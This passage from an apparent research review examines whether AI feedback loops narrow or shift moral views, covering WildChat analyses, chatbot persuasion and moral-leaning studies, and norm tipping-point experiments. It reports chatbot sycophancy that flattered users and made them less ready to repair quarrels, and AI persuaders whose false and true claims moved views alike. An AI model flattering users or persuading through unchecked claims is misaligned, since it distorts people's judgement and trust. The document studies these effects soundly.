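Moral and political opinions are harder to express as numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played both the hundred people and the authority, and this simulation produced the Ginsburg result described earlier. The opening opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of a view. Besides Ginsburg's decision not to retire, the topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics.

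In each round, a simulated person tells the authority her belief. The authority looks at beliefs from the rest of the group and states its own, and she then updates hers. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scores every belief between 0 and 1 by which of two opposed statements it is closer to. On all four topics, the group's beliefs ended up near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across eight runs.

Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that the loop entrenches people's existing values, but in these runs it often changed opinions first, as in the Ginsburg group's move to about 0.9. On population decline, some simulated people first warned that a shrinking workforce would harm innovation, then later said that a well-managed decline would benefit future generations. On public discourse, some stopped blaming Trump's lies and settled on a vaguer mixture of social, political and media causes.

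In one printed exchange, a simulated person thinks that Ginsburg lost her legacy because of her pride. The authority replies that her decision to stay on the Court may have reflected resilience and dedication, and the person then believes that Ginsburg's resilience justified staying. In all five printed consultations, the authority's stated belief either defends Ginsburg or softens the criticism, even when the person has just called the decision selfish. This suggests that the language model's tendency toward generous, balanced phrasing helped push the group in one direction.

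The instructions probably also made convergence more likely. The researchers told each simulated person that the authority had expertise, and how far to trust it. They required an unambiguous opinion of fewer than ten words and ruled out the reply that the issue is complex. Real users can remain undecided or change the subject. The researchers also told the authority to choose the existing belief that best represented its own. When one source keeps picking a single opinion from a pool and repeating it, variety can disappear by chance alone.

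The scores may also overstate how extreme the final opinions were. One end of the Ginsburg scale is the claim that her refusal to retire was catastrophic, but the other is the fairly mild claim that it was a personal choice which does not diminish her legacy. A run in which the authority could not see the group's beliefs would help to separate the effect of the loop from the language model's own leanings, but Qiu and colleagues describe no such run.

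A simpler version of the simulation leaves the same ambiguity. In it, only the authority was a language model, and the simulated people followed the rules of probability exactly. The group's confidence that Barack Obama was a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89. The feedback loop may have magnified a small chance lean, or the authority may have introduced the lean.

Qiu and colleagues also report an abandoned design. Simulated users asked a chatbot tutor questions about a shared list of a hundred statements, then added what they had learned and moved items up or down the list. To keep the list at a hundred, the program dropped the lowest-ranked statements after each round. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list: research integrity in one, and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers stopped dropping statements, the lock-in disappeared.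 They concluded that the limit on the list had caused it, rather than the loop between users and tutor. It is helpful that they reported this, because it shows that a simulation can produce lock-in for reasons that have little to do with the hypothesis.

### Did real conversations become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The dataset they used covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over twelve months in 2023 and 2024. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated because each began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others. If the feedback loop narrows people's thinking, users' messages should become less varied over time, and the narrowing should speed up whenever a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

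To measure variety, the researchers had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all. A clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad groups at the top. The main analysis uses only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

Their measure, lineage diversity, compares random pairs of concepts from users' messages. For each pair, it finds the smallest cluster in the tree that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and C is the number in that cluster, the formula is:

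lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log(T)

If the concepts in every pair are so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, T/C is always 1 and the score is 1. If all the concepts are identical, the score is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, a set of messages would score 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing both concepts in each pair always had a thousand concepts.

Repetition strongly affects this score. Suppose that, in the same tree, one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice and all the other pairs are completely unrelated. The average of T/C is then about a thousand, and the score again falls to 0.5. An election or a war that makes many users mention the same name could therefore lower the score sharply without narrowing anyone's views.

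A more basic limitation is that the measure tracks what people write about, not their opinions about it. Two users who argue for and against abortion raise much the same concepts, so the score might not change if one converted the other. A community could also discuss a growing range of moral questions while increasingly agreeing on the answers. Qiu and colleagues call diversity loss an early indicator of lock-in and accept that it is a weaker condition, but it does not directly measure agreement.

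Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included every kind of concept, variety fell for both models. They suggest that users may have used the two models for different kinds of task, but admit that this wouldn't explain such a large difference on value-laden concepts. A general narrowing of moral thought should have appeared with both models.

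They then tested for the effect of new versions with a regression kink design. This method fits one curve to the data before a known date and another to the data after it, and checks whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences, such as the gradual spread of chatbots, change smoothly and so shouldn't produce a kink on that day. The data covered three version changes, and on the main measure the trend turned downward at all three. But the result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update depended on the measure used, as several others showed no significant change and one suggested greater variety.

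A kink on the right date doesn't show that the feedback loop caused it. A new version may differ from the old one in abilities, style and the topics it refuses to discuss, as well as in the human opinions it has absorbed. If the new version became more evasive about religion, for example, users might stop raising the subject. The researchers also assume that each version learned from newer human data, and that WildChat users are similar enough to ChatGPT users in general for the loop to show up in their conversations.

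To check whether individuals changed, they followed the most active 1% of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. They tested whether variety fell faster after version updates, adjusting for each user's identity, the date, the language and several other factors. The estimated change was downward on all six measures. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if the updates had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

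| Measure | What it captures | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | How unrelated pairs of moral, political and religious concepts are | 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, everything | The same for all concepts, including suspected automated use | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, automated use removed | The same for all concepts in the remaining conversations | 0.35 |
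| Depth diversity, value-laden concepts | A variant that allows for an uneven tree | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | How evenly messages spread across topics | 0.035 |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | How little the topics of two conversations overlap | 0.030 |

Only the last two are significant, and the researchers treat both as secondary because neither accounts for how topics relate to one another. Testing six measures also makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which none of the measures reaches, although that correction is harsh for measures that overlap this much.

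In their conference summary, Qiu and colleagues describe noticeable and sustained drops in variety immediately after new versions appeared, a much firmer claim than these results support. They are more careful in the limitations section of the full paper, where they call the evidence preliminary, accept that other causes may remain, and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur.

### Whose conversations were these?

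WildChat's users chose to take part, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), another study of the same conversations, notes that the collectors relied on opt-in consent through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. People who go there for free access to a model and agree to share what they type may well differ from the public.

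Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that the two groups of users differ a great deal, and that WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Even among people who used the services on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 22% of WildChat conversations but under 4% of Copilot ones, and programming made up 15% compared with 5%. This undermines the assumption that WildChat represents ChatGPT use in general.

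The variety of concepts in WildChat could also fall because different people start using the chatbot, even if nobody's thinking narrows. Over six months, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot requests, though individual users hardly changed their habits. Most of the change came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently from the start.

Following the same users over time avoids this problem in principle, which makes the individual-level results above more valuable than the overall trends. But Hicke and Tomlinson warn that tracking people in WildChat by their scrambled internet addresses is unreliable. Someone who changes device or network may appear as several people, and people who share a connection may appear as one.

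Habit could also explain a fall in concept variety. Copilot users covered 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of their time on the service than at the beginning, apparently because they found what the chatbot was good for and stuck to it. This kind of narrowing can happen without retraining the chatbot or influencing anyone's values. Habit may not explain the WildChat results, since light and moderate users explored more over time and heavy users showed no significant change, but a study of concept variety needs to rule it out.

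No replication of the WildChat analysis appears to have been published. The closest precedent is research on recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, but that research is also inconclusive. Qiu and colleagues cite studies that found echo chambers and others that did not, and note that systematic reviews have not yet reached a definite conclusion.

Randomised experiments could separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that changes over a year. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run them on their own services, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the chatbot answers volunteers see. Existing experiments on AI persuasion mostly test only how the chatbot affects the user. To test for lock-in, an experiment would also have to feed the users' changed opinions back into the model, repeat the cycle, and then give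 the group good evidence against the view it had settled on.

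## Can AI systems shift moral attitudes, and in which direction?

AI systems can shift people's moral attitudes in experiments, and part of the shift lasts for weeks. It is much less clear whether the chatbots people actually use push most users in the same direction, which is also necessary for moral drift across a whole society. If half of all chatbots made their users stricter and the other half made them more lenient, opinions would move apart, but the average would hardly change.

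### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of influence in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most increases overall well-being.

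To measure people's own leanings, the researchers used twenty dilemmas in which someone considers a harmful act. In ten of them the harm would bring a large benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both theories reject it. Comparing the two sets helps to separate people who weigh outcomes from people who simply don't mind harm. The method yields two scores:

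- utilitarian score = (share of harms rejected when the benefit is small) − (share rejected when the benefit is large)
- deontological score = (share rejected when the benefit is large) ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and four of the ten with large ones gets a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A person's two scores can therefore both be high or both be low.

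In the first experiment, 124 people judged the twenty dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all of them with one of the chatbots, in about fifty exchanges, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. The two groups started out level, and the table shows how far apart they were later, in standard deviations.

| Gap between the groups | Straight after discussion | Two weeks later |
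|---|---|---|
| Deontological leaning | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian leaning | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects for a single session. With a gap of 0.90, the average person in one group scored higher than about 82% of the other group. With a gap of 0.53, the average person scored higher than about 70%.

The gap in deontological leaning shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight and infer that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. The follow-up reused the dilemmas that participants had discussed, so they could have remembered their earlier verdicts without accepting the principles behind them. New dilemmas would have been a better test. Still, the result agrees with the earlier experiment in which brief chatbot conversations moved moral judgments for at least 14 days.

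### Did the shift reach people's decisions?

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect carried over to questions the chatbots had never raised. Compared with a control group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, users of the deontological chatbot leaned more towards deontology by 0.77 standard deviations, and users of the utilitarian one leaned more towards utilitarianism by 0.67. Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering eleven new policies, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it.

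By shifting people's moral leanings, the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the eleven policies and willingness to vote for all eleven, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points. The policies included abortion rights and gun restrictions as well as the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, so the shift did not favour the political left or right. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the drop in support. Someone who worries about taking part in a wrong may prefer not to endorse anything new, because leaving things as they are feels less like acting. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

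If the result holds up, a chatbot that reasons from strict rules could make its users more attached to existing law, whatever its content. This would be closer to lock-in than to drift. But every policy on the list was new, so the study can't show that people had become wary of change in general. To show that, it would also need to include proposals to repeal existing laws.

The participants only said how they would vote on imaginary proposals. The estimates also combine two links: the chatbot changed people's leanings, and people with stronger deontological leanings liked the policies less. Random assignment supports only the first link, since something else about strongly deontological people might explain why they liked the policies less. For a few policies, the range of plausible effects barely excludes zero.

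### Better than expert persuaders

Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote with an opinionated AI writing assistant moved towards its opinion. AI systems have since become much more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted ratings, compared with a non-political chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

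| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Even so, after allowing for chance, there was no sign that any debater or other human persuader did better than the AI's average.

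The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost instantly and averaged 294 words a message, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views moved.

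These were policy attitudes, which are only partly moral. A final experiment measured real moral behaviour, though with little money at stake. Participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

All of these systems were following instructions to persuade, and the chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study had a moral theory built in. Most people use a general-purpose chatbot that has not been told to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary chats about politics can shift views too, but the effect of deliberate persuasion is probably a rough upper limit on what an unintended lean could do in one conversation.

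### How a small bias grows

An AI system can develop an unintended bias from a human bias too small for anyone to notice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot traced such a bias from people to a machine and then to other people. Fifty participants saw arrays of twelve faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

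New participants then did the same task, but after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They had shown no overall bias before they began seeing the network's answers. By the last round, 61% of their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, were "more sad". No such bias developed when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

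The bias grew from 53% to 65% because networks amplify a bias more when the human judgments they learn from are noisy. Suppose that the answers in the training data bear no relation to the faces, except that 53% of them are "more sad". The network's best strategy is then to answer "more sad" every time, which is right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot's network did this when they trained it on random labels with this lean, but its bias stayed at three percentage points when they trained it on accurate labels with the same lean.

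Moral ratings are often noisy in this sense, because people disagree and nothing in the question predicts who will give which answer. A chatbot trained to give the preferred answer might turn a narrow majority among raters into a nearly uniform reply. This effect is plausible, but it is inferred from a small image classifier, which is a very different kind of system, and developers can train models to present several views.

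Participants learned less bias from the network when the researchers told them it was another person. In a separate task, people judged the direction of moving dots. They underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them, but working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85% of them. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants picked which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group, which looked at abstract patterns, showed no such increase.

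None of these tasks involved moral judgment, and the researchers did not test how long the bias lasted. They also never retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. The experiments therefore support each half of the feedback loop, but they do not show that bias keeps growing with each round.

### Which way do the models lean?

If several popular models have similar moral leanings, they could shift their users' attitudes in the same direction. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested for shared leanings by giving 21 models from six companies a survey that a representative sample of Americans had taken for a 2015 study. The survey has 116 short scenes of minor or serious wrongs, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how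 wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4.

The scenes are based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed to explain moral disagreement. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more evenly. Models and people ranked the scenes in roughly the same order, but the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly.

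For nearly every company, the larger and more capable models lay further from the human average. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who expects better models to reflect people more faithfully, but it depends on the models' positions on a two-dimensional summary of their ratings, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The human sample is also a decade older than the models' answers, so if Americans' views have moved toward the models' since 2015, the models may be closer to today's public than the comparison suggests.

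Takemoto found the opposite relation with size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations with human answers in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions worldwide about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as age, species and the number of lives, influenced a model's choices, then calculated the overall distance between these nine influences and the human ones. Each tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%, so a model a thousand times larger would be about half as far away.

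The two results can both be right. Takemoto's smallest models had about 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and his largest had about 1,000 billion. The small ones varied widely, and some may have handled the dilemmas badly, in which case greater size mostly made models more competent. Kirgis compared commercial models that could all handle the questions. The questions also differ, since deciding how many lives to save doesn't reveal much about loyalty or respect for authority. The finding that larger models' answers are further from people's is therefore not a general law, since it comes from one survey and one American sample.

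Whether models resemble one another matters at least as much for drift. Takemoto found that larger models cluster more tightly, which would make their influence more uniform. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger sign of uniformity. It scored over 600 answers from 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. At the lowest stages people reason from punishment and self-interest, at the middle ones from social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles such as universal rights. About 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% of people's. Only 10% of the models' answers were at stage 4, compared with half of people's.

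Model size had little effect on the scores. The models' averages ranged from 5.0 to 6.0, and even an 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.2. Scores also varied little with the type of dilemma, although people tend to reason differently about different problems. Some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way.

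Other language models scored the 13 models and may favour the same style, and developers train chatbots to talk about rights and harm in much the same terms that Kohlberg ranked highest. Psychologists also dispute his theory. But even if the scores reflect only a way of talking, all 13 models share it. Users could pick up the habit of defending their views by appeal to universal principles, and give less weight to appeals to custom or duty. However, Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, so we can't tell from the scores which choices users would come to favour.

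Chatbots may also push people further towards the views they already hold. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026) of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. Sycophantic answers were common across leading systems, and they made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, but more trusting of the chatbot. On a divisive question such as abortion, flattery should leave each side's views unchanged or harden them. In personal conflicts, it moves people in the same direction, because users on every side of a quarrel become less ready to apologise.

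### From a conversation to a society

The effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after their policy discussions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on charitable giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. Participants also encountered friends, news and other chatbots during those months, so the declines include any effect of those influences.

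Repeated conversations about a topic could offset the decay, although the researchers didn't test this. As an invented example, suppose each conversation moves a person by one point, and four-fifths of the accumulated shift survives each month. At that rate, about 11% of a single shift would remain after ten months, close to the 14% in the follow-up. With one conversation a month, the shift would level off at five points, where each month's loss would cancel that month's gain. With one conversation a year, it would never get much above one point. Decay would therefore limit drift but not prevent it, and a slight but constant lean can matter more than a single powerful argument.

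We don't know which of these cases is closer to real life. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Someone who mainly uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may encounter almost no moral content. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people encounter a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. They also note that the effect on society depends on what the chatbot replaces. An hour with a mildly slanted chatbot could leave someone with more moderate views if she would otherwise have spent it on partisan videos.

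Differences between models would weaken any common pull on users' moral attitudes. Kirgis found that OpenAI's models formed a cluster of their own, while those of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI tended to be closer to the human average. If people choose chatbots whose outlook they like, they will probably form several groups whose views move apart. The two chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had this effect on a small scale. But a few companies decide which positions their systems will argue for, and if they all make similar choices, competing products will push users in the same direction.

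None of the studies above combined the two kinds of evidence. An experiment that did so would measure the moral lean of ordinary commercial chatbots, give them to people for several months, and check whether each user moved towards their chatbot's lean. The search of WildChat for narrowing conversations could not show whether users' views moved, because it recorded topics and not opinions. Even a two-point shift in the average might matter if it brought the number of people rejecting a norm to the level at which others begin to abandon it too, but for most moral questions nobody knows what that level is.

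### Does persuasion by argument count as drift?

Moral drift excludes change for reasons people would endorse on reflection, so one can argue that much of what these experiments measured isn't drift. The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study explained their principles and answered objections. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had instructions to persuade by supplying information, and 37 relevant facts are a better reason to change one's mind than 12. If a friend had made the same arguments, we would say she had convinced someone, and it seems arbitrary to describe the change differently because a machine made them. Some of the effect also lasted for months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

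The first reason to call it drift concerns accuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up. Few people, on reflection, would endorse changing their minds because of false claims or simply because they heard many claims.

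Chance also decided which chatbot participants talked to in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, and so which moral theory they came to favour. With the other chatbot, they would probably have leaned the other way and felt just as convinced. Even if both theories have good arguments behind them, participants heard only one side, so their new leanings don't show what they would think after hearing both. A student who reads Kant before Mill also starts with one side, but usually goes on to read the other.

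Each answer is right about some of the participants in these experiments. A participant who would keep her new view after checking the claims and hearing the best reply has changed her mind for reasons. Someone else could have the same conversation and adopt the same view, but if he would drop it once a false statistic was corrected, he has drifted. Attitude scores taken before and after a conversation can't distinguish the two. The face-judging experiment is easier to classify because the network gave no arguments. Following it could still have been sensible if participants had good reason to think it was more accurate than they were, but they were copying a bias it had learned from people like them.

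## How do social norms change suddenly, and what does AI alter?

A social norm can change suddenly when many people are ready to abandon it but each is waiting for others to go first. People prefer to follow a norm as long as they expect most others to follow it and to think that everyone should. Private opinion may turn against a norm for decades with little visible effect, until a few public acts of dissent make it safe for others to dissent. AI systems could hasten or delay such a change, or start a similarly sudden shift towards a view that few people hold. The evidence for these effects is indirect, because most of it comes from experiments without AI.

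*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) mentions the turn against smoking in public places, the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage, and the end of handshakes when COVID-19 arrived. The virus explains the last of these. Laws contributed to some other changes, but such laws are often a response to shifting attitudes and social pressure, so we still need to explain why attitudes shifted when they did.

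### How one person can decide the outcome

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted, another has a threshold of 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. Once the first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

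If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

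The same reasoning works for any set of thresholds. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of people have joined after two rounds, for example, the third-round share is the proportion of people with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r), the share of people with a threshold of r or less, equals r, the share who have already joined, because nobody else's threshold has been reached.

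As Macy and Evtushenko observe, Granovetter shifted attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed. In one example, he considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, about six people riot, but if it is just over 12.2, nearly everyone does. With the wider spread, a few more people have very low thresholds, and they are enough to set off the large group in the middle.

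Chatbots with opposite moral leanings could therefore change behaviour even if they left the average view unchanged. If they made people's thresholds for breaking a norm more varied, they could start a cascade, in which each person's change of behaviour prompts others to change theirs. No experiment has tested this, and a person's opinion of a norm is not the same as her threshold for breaking it.

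### Why a disliked norm can look secure

Granovetter takes thresholds as given, whereas Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, derives them from a conflict between what people believe and what they dare to say. His subject is political revolution, but the argument also fits moral norms. A person's private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference is the one she expresses to others. Preference falsification occurs when the two differ.

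In Kuran's model, a person weighs two things when deciding which side to support in public. Other people reward or punish her for her choice, and each side can offer more as it gains supporters. She also feels discomfort when she says what she doesn't believe. She ignores her own effect on the political outcome because it is negligible. The government's strongest private opponents therefore speak out first, since pretending is most uncomfortable for them, and its strongest private supporters hold out longest.

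In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government in public at first. If people expect the opposition to have less than 50% support, fewer join than expected, and support falls back to zero. If they expect more than 50%, support settles at 80%. In a second example, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, which lowers the tipping point to 20%. Once expectations pass that point, everyone joins. Public support for the government is unanimous at the start of both examples, so an observer who counted public statements would miss the difference.

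Discontent alone is not enough to change a norm. In another case, a fifth of the population privately holds the most extreme opposition view, but nobody voices it because each person would face the punishment alone.

Kuran uses the theory to explain why revolutions surprise even the people with the most at stake. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran also lists the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election as surprises. The last two were decided by secret ballot, so people could act on a hidden view without waiting for anyone else.

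These cases fit the theory but are weak tests of it. Private preferences are hard to observe before a revolution, and afterwards people have good reason to claim they always opposed the losing side. Better evidence comes from studies that measure private views before anything changes.

### Mistaken beliefs about other people

When everyone hides dissent, people may also misjudge how common it is. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it.

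Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured this kind of mistake in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say over whether their wives worked. They brought together about 500 young married men in Riyadh and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. 87% agreed, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room did. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure, and let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

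The researchers had only reported what other men thought, without arguing for women's employment. The result is strong evidence that a false belief about others' views can hold back behaviour that people privately accept. But the experiment followed individual couples, so it can't show whether the first families to act would have led a whole community to follow.

### How large must a committed minority be?

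*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a few determined people could overturn an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, people working for them, who always used a different name.

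In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the groups with 25 to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it, and in the group with 31%, everyone did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The change is so abrupt because the chance of converting someone rises much faster than the size of the committed minority. In Centola and colleagues' model, people remember about their last twelve partners and use the name that most of them used. Suppose 15% of a group is committed to a new name and everyone else still uses the old one. The chance that at least seven of someone's last twelve partners were committed is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each convert makes the next conversion more likely, so a modest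 increase in the minority can turn occasional, temporary conversions into a cascade.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. Their model gives a lower tipping point for people with shorter memories and a slightly higher one for people attached to the old convention. The participants in their experiment were naming a stranger's face, so they had no such attachment. Someone who thinks a norm is sacred might never give it up, however many people around her did, and the experiment gives no estimate of the tipping point for norms like that.

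### Norms that outlive their supporters

The names in that experiment were all equally good. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a norm that becomes harmful to the people who follow it. They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, and blue became the norm. Then, one by one, members began to earn more from green, until all of them would have been better off if the whole society had switched. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was largest for those whose colour was rarest, so the first people to choose green paid the most.

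The tipping point depends on two amounts: b, the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour, and p, the maximum penalty for a mismatch. It is the share of the society that must have switched before someone who expects to influence nobody would gain by switching too:

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

The tipping point is 43% if the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of the penalty. People who think they can hasten the change will move earlier. By the model's formula, someone would go first at the 43% setting only if she expected her choice to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. At the 30% setting, one and a half rounds would be enough.

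The researchers ran six societies under each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
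| Fewer members | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Members who could set the penalty tended to raise it over time, apparently to avoid a messy transition. Those who had just lost a lot from a mismatch were especially likely to raise it. A society may therefore punish dissent more severely just when its members would gain from allowing it.

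Pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the blue norm survived, because everyone knew how quickly preferences were changing. The poll worked anyway: members could probably have worked out most of what it revealed about the average preference, but it gave them a shared reason to expect others to move. Faster news had no such effect and led to fewer attempts at change, probably because would-be leaders saw sooner that nearly everyone was still choosing blue.

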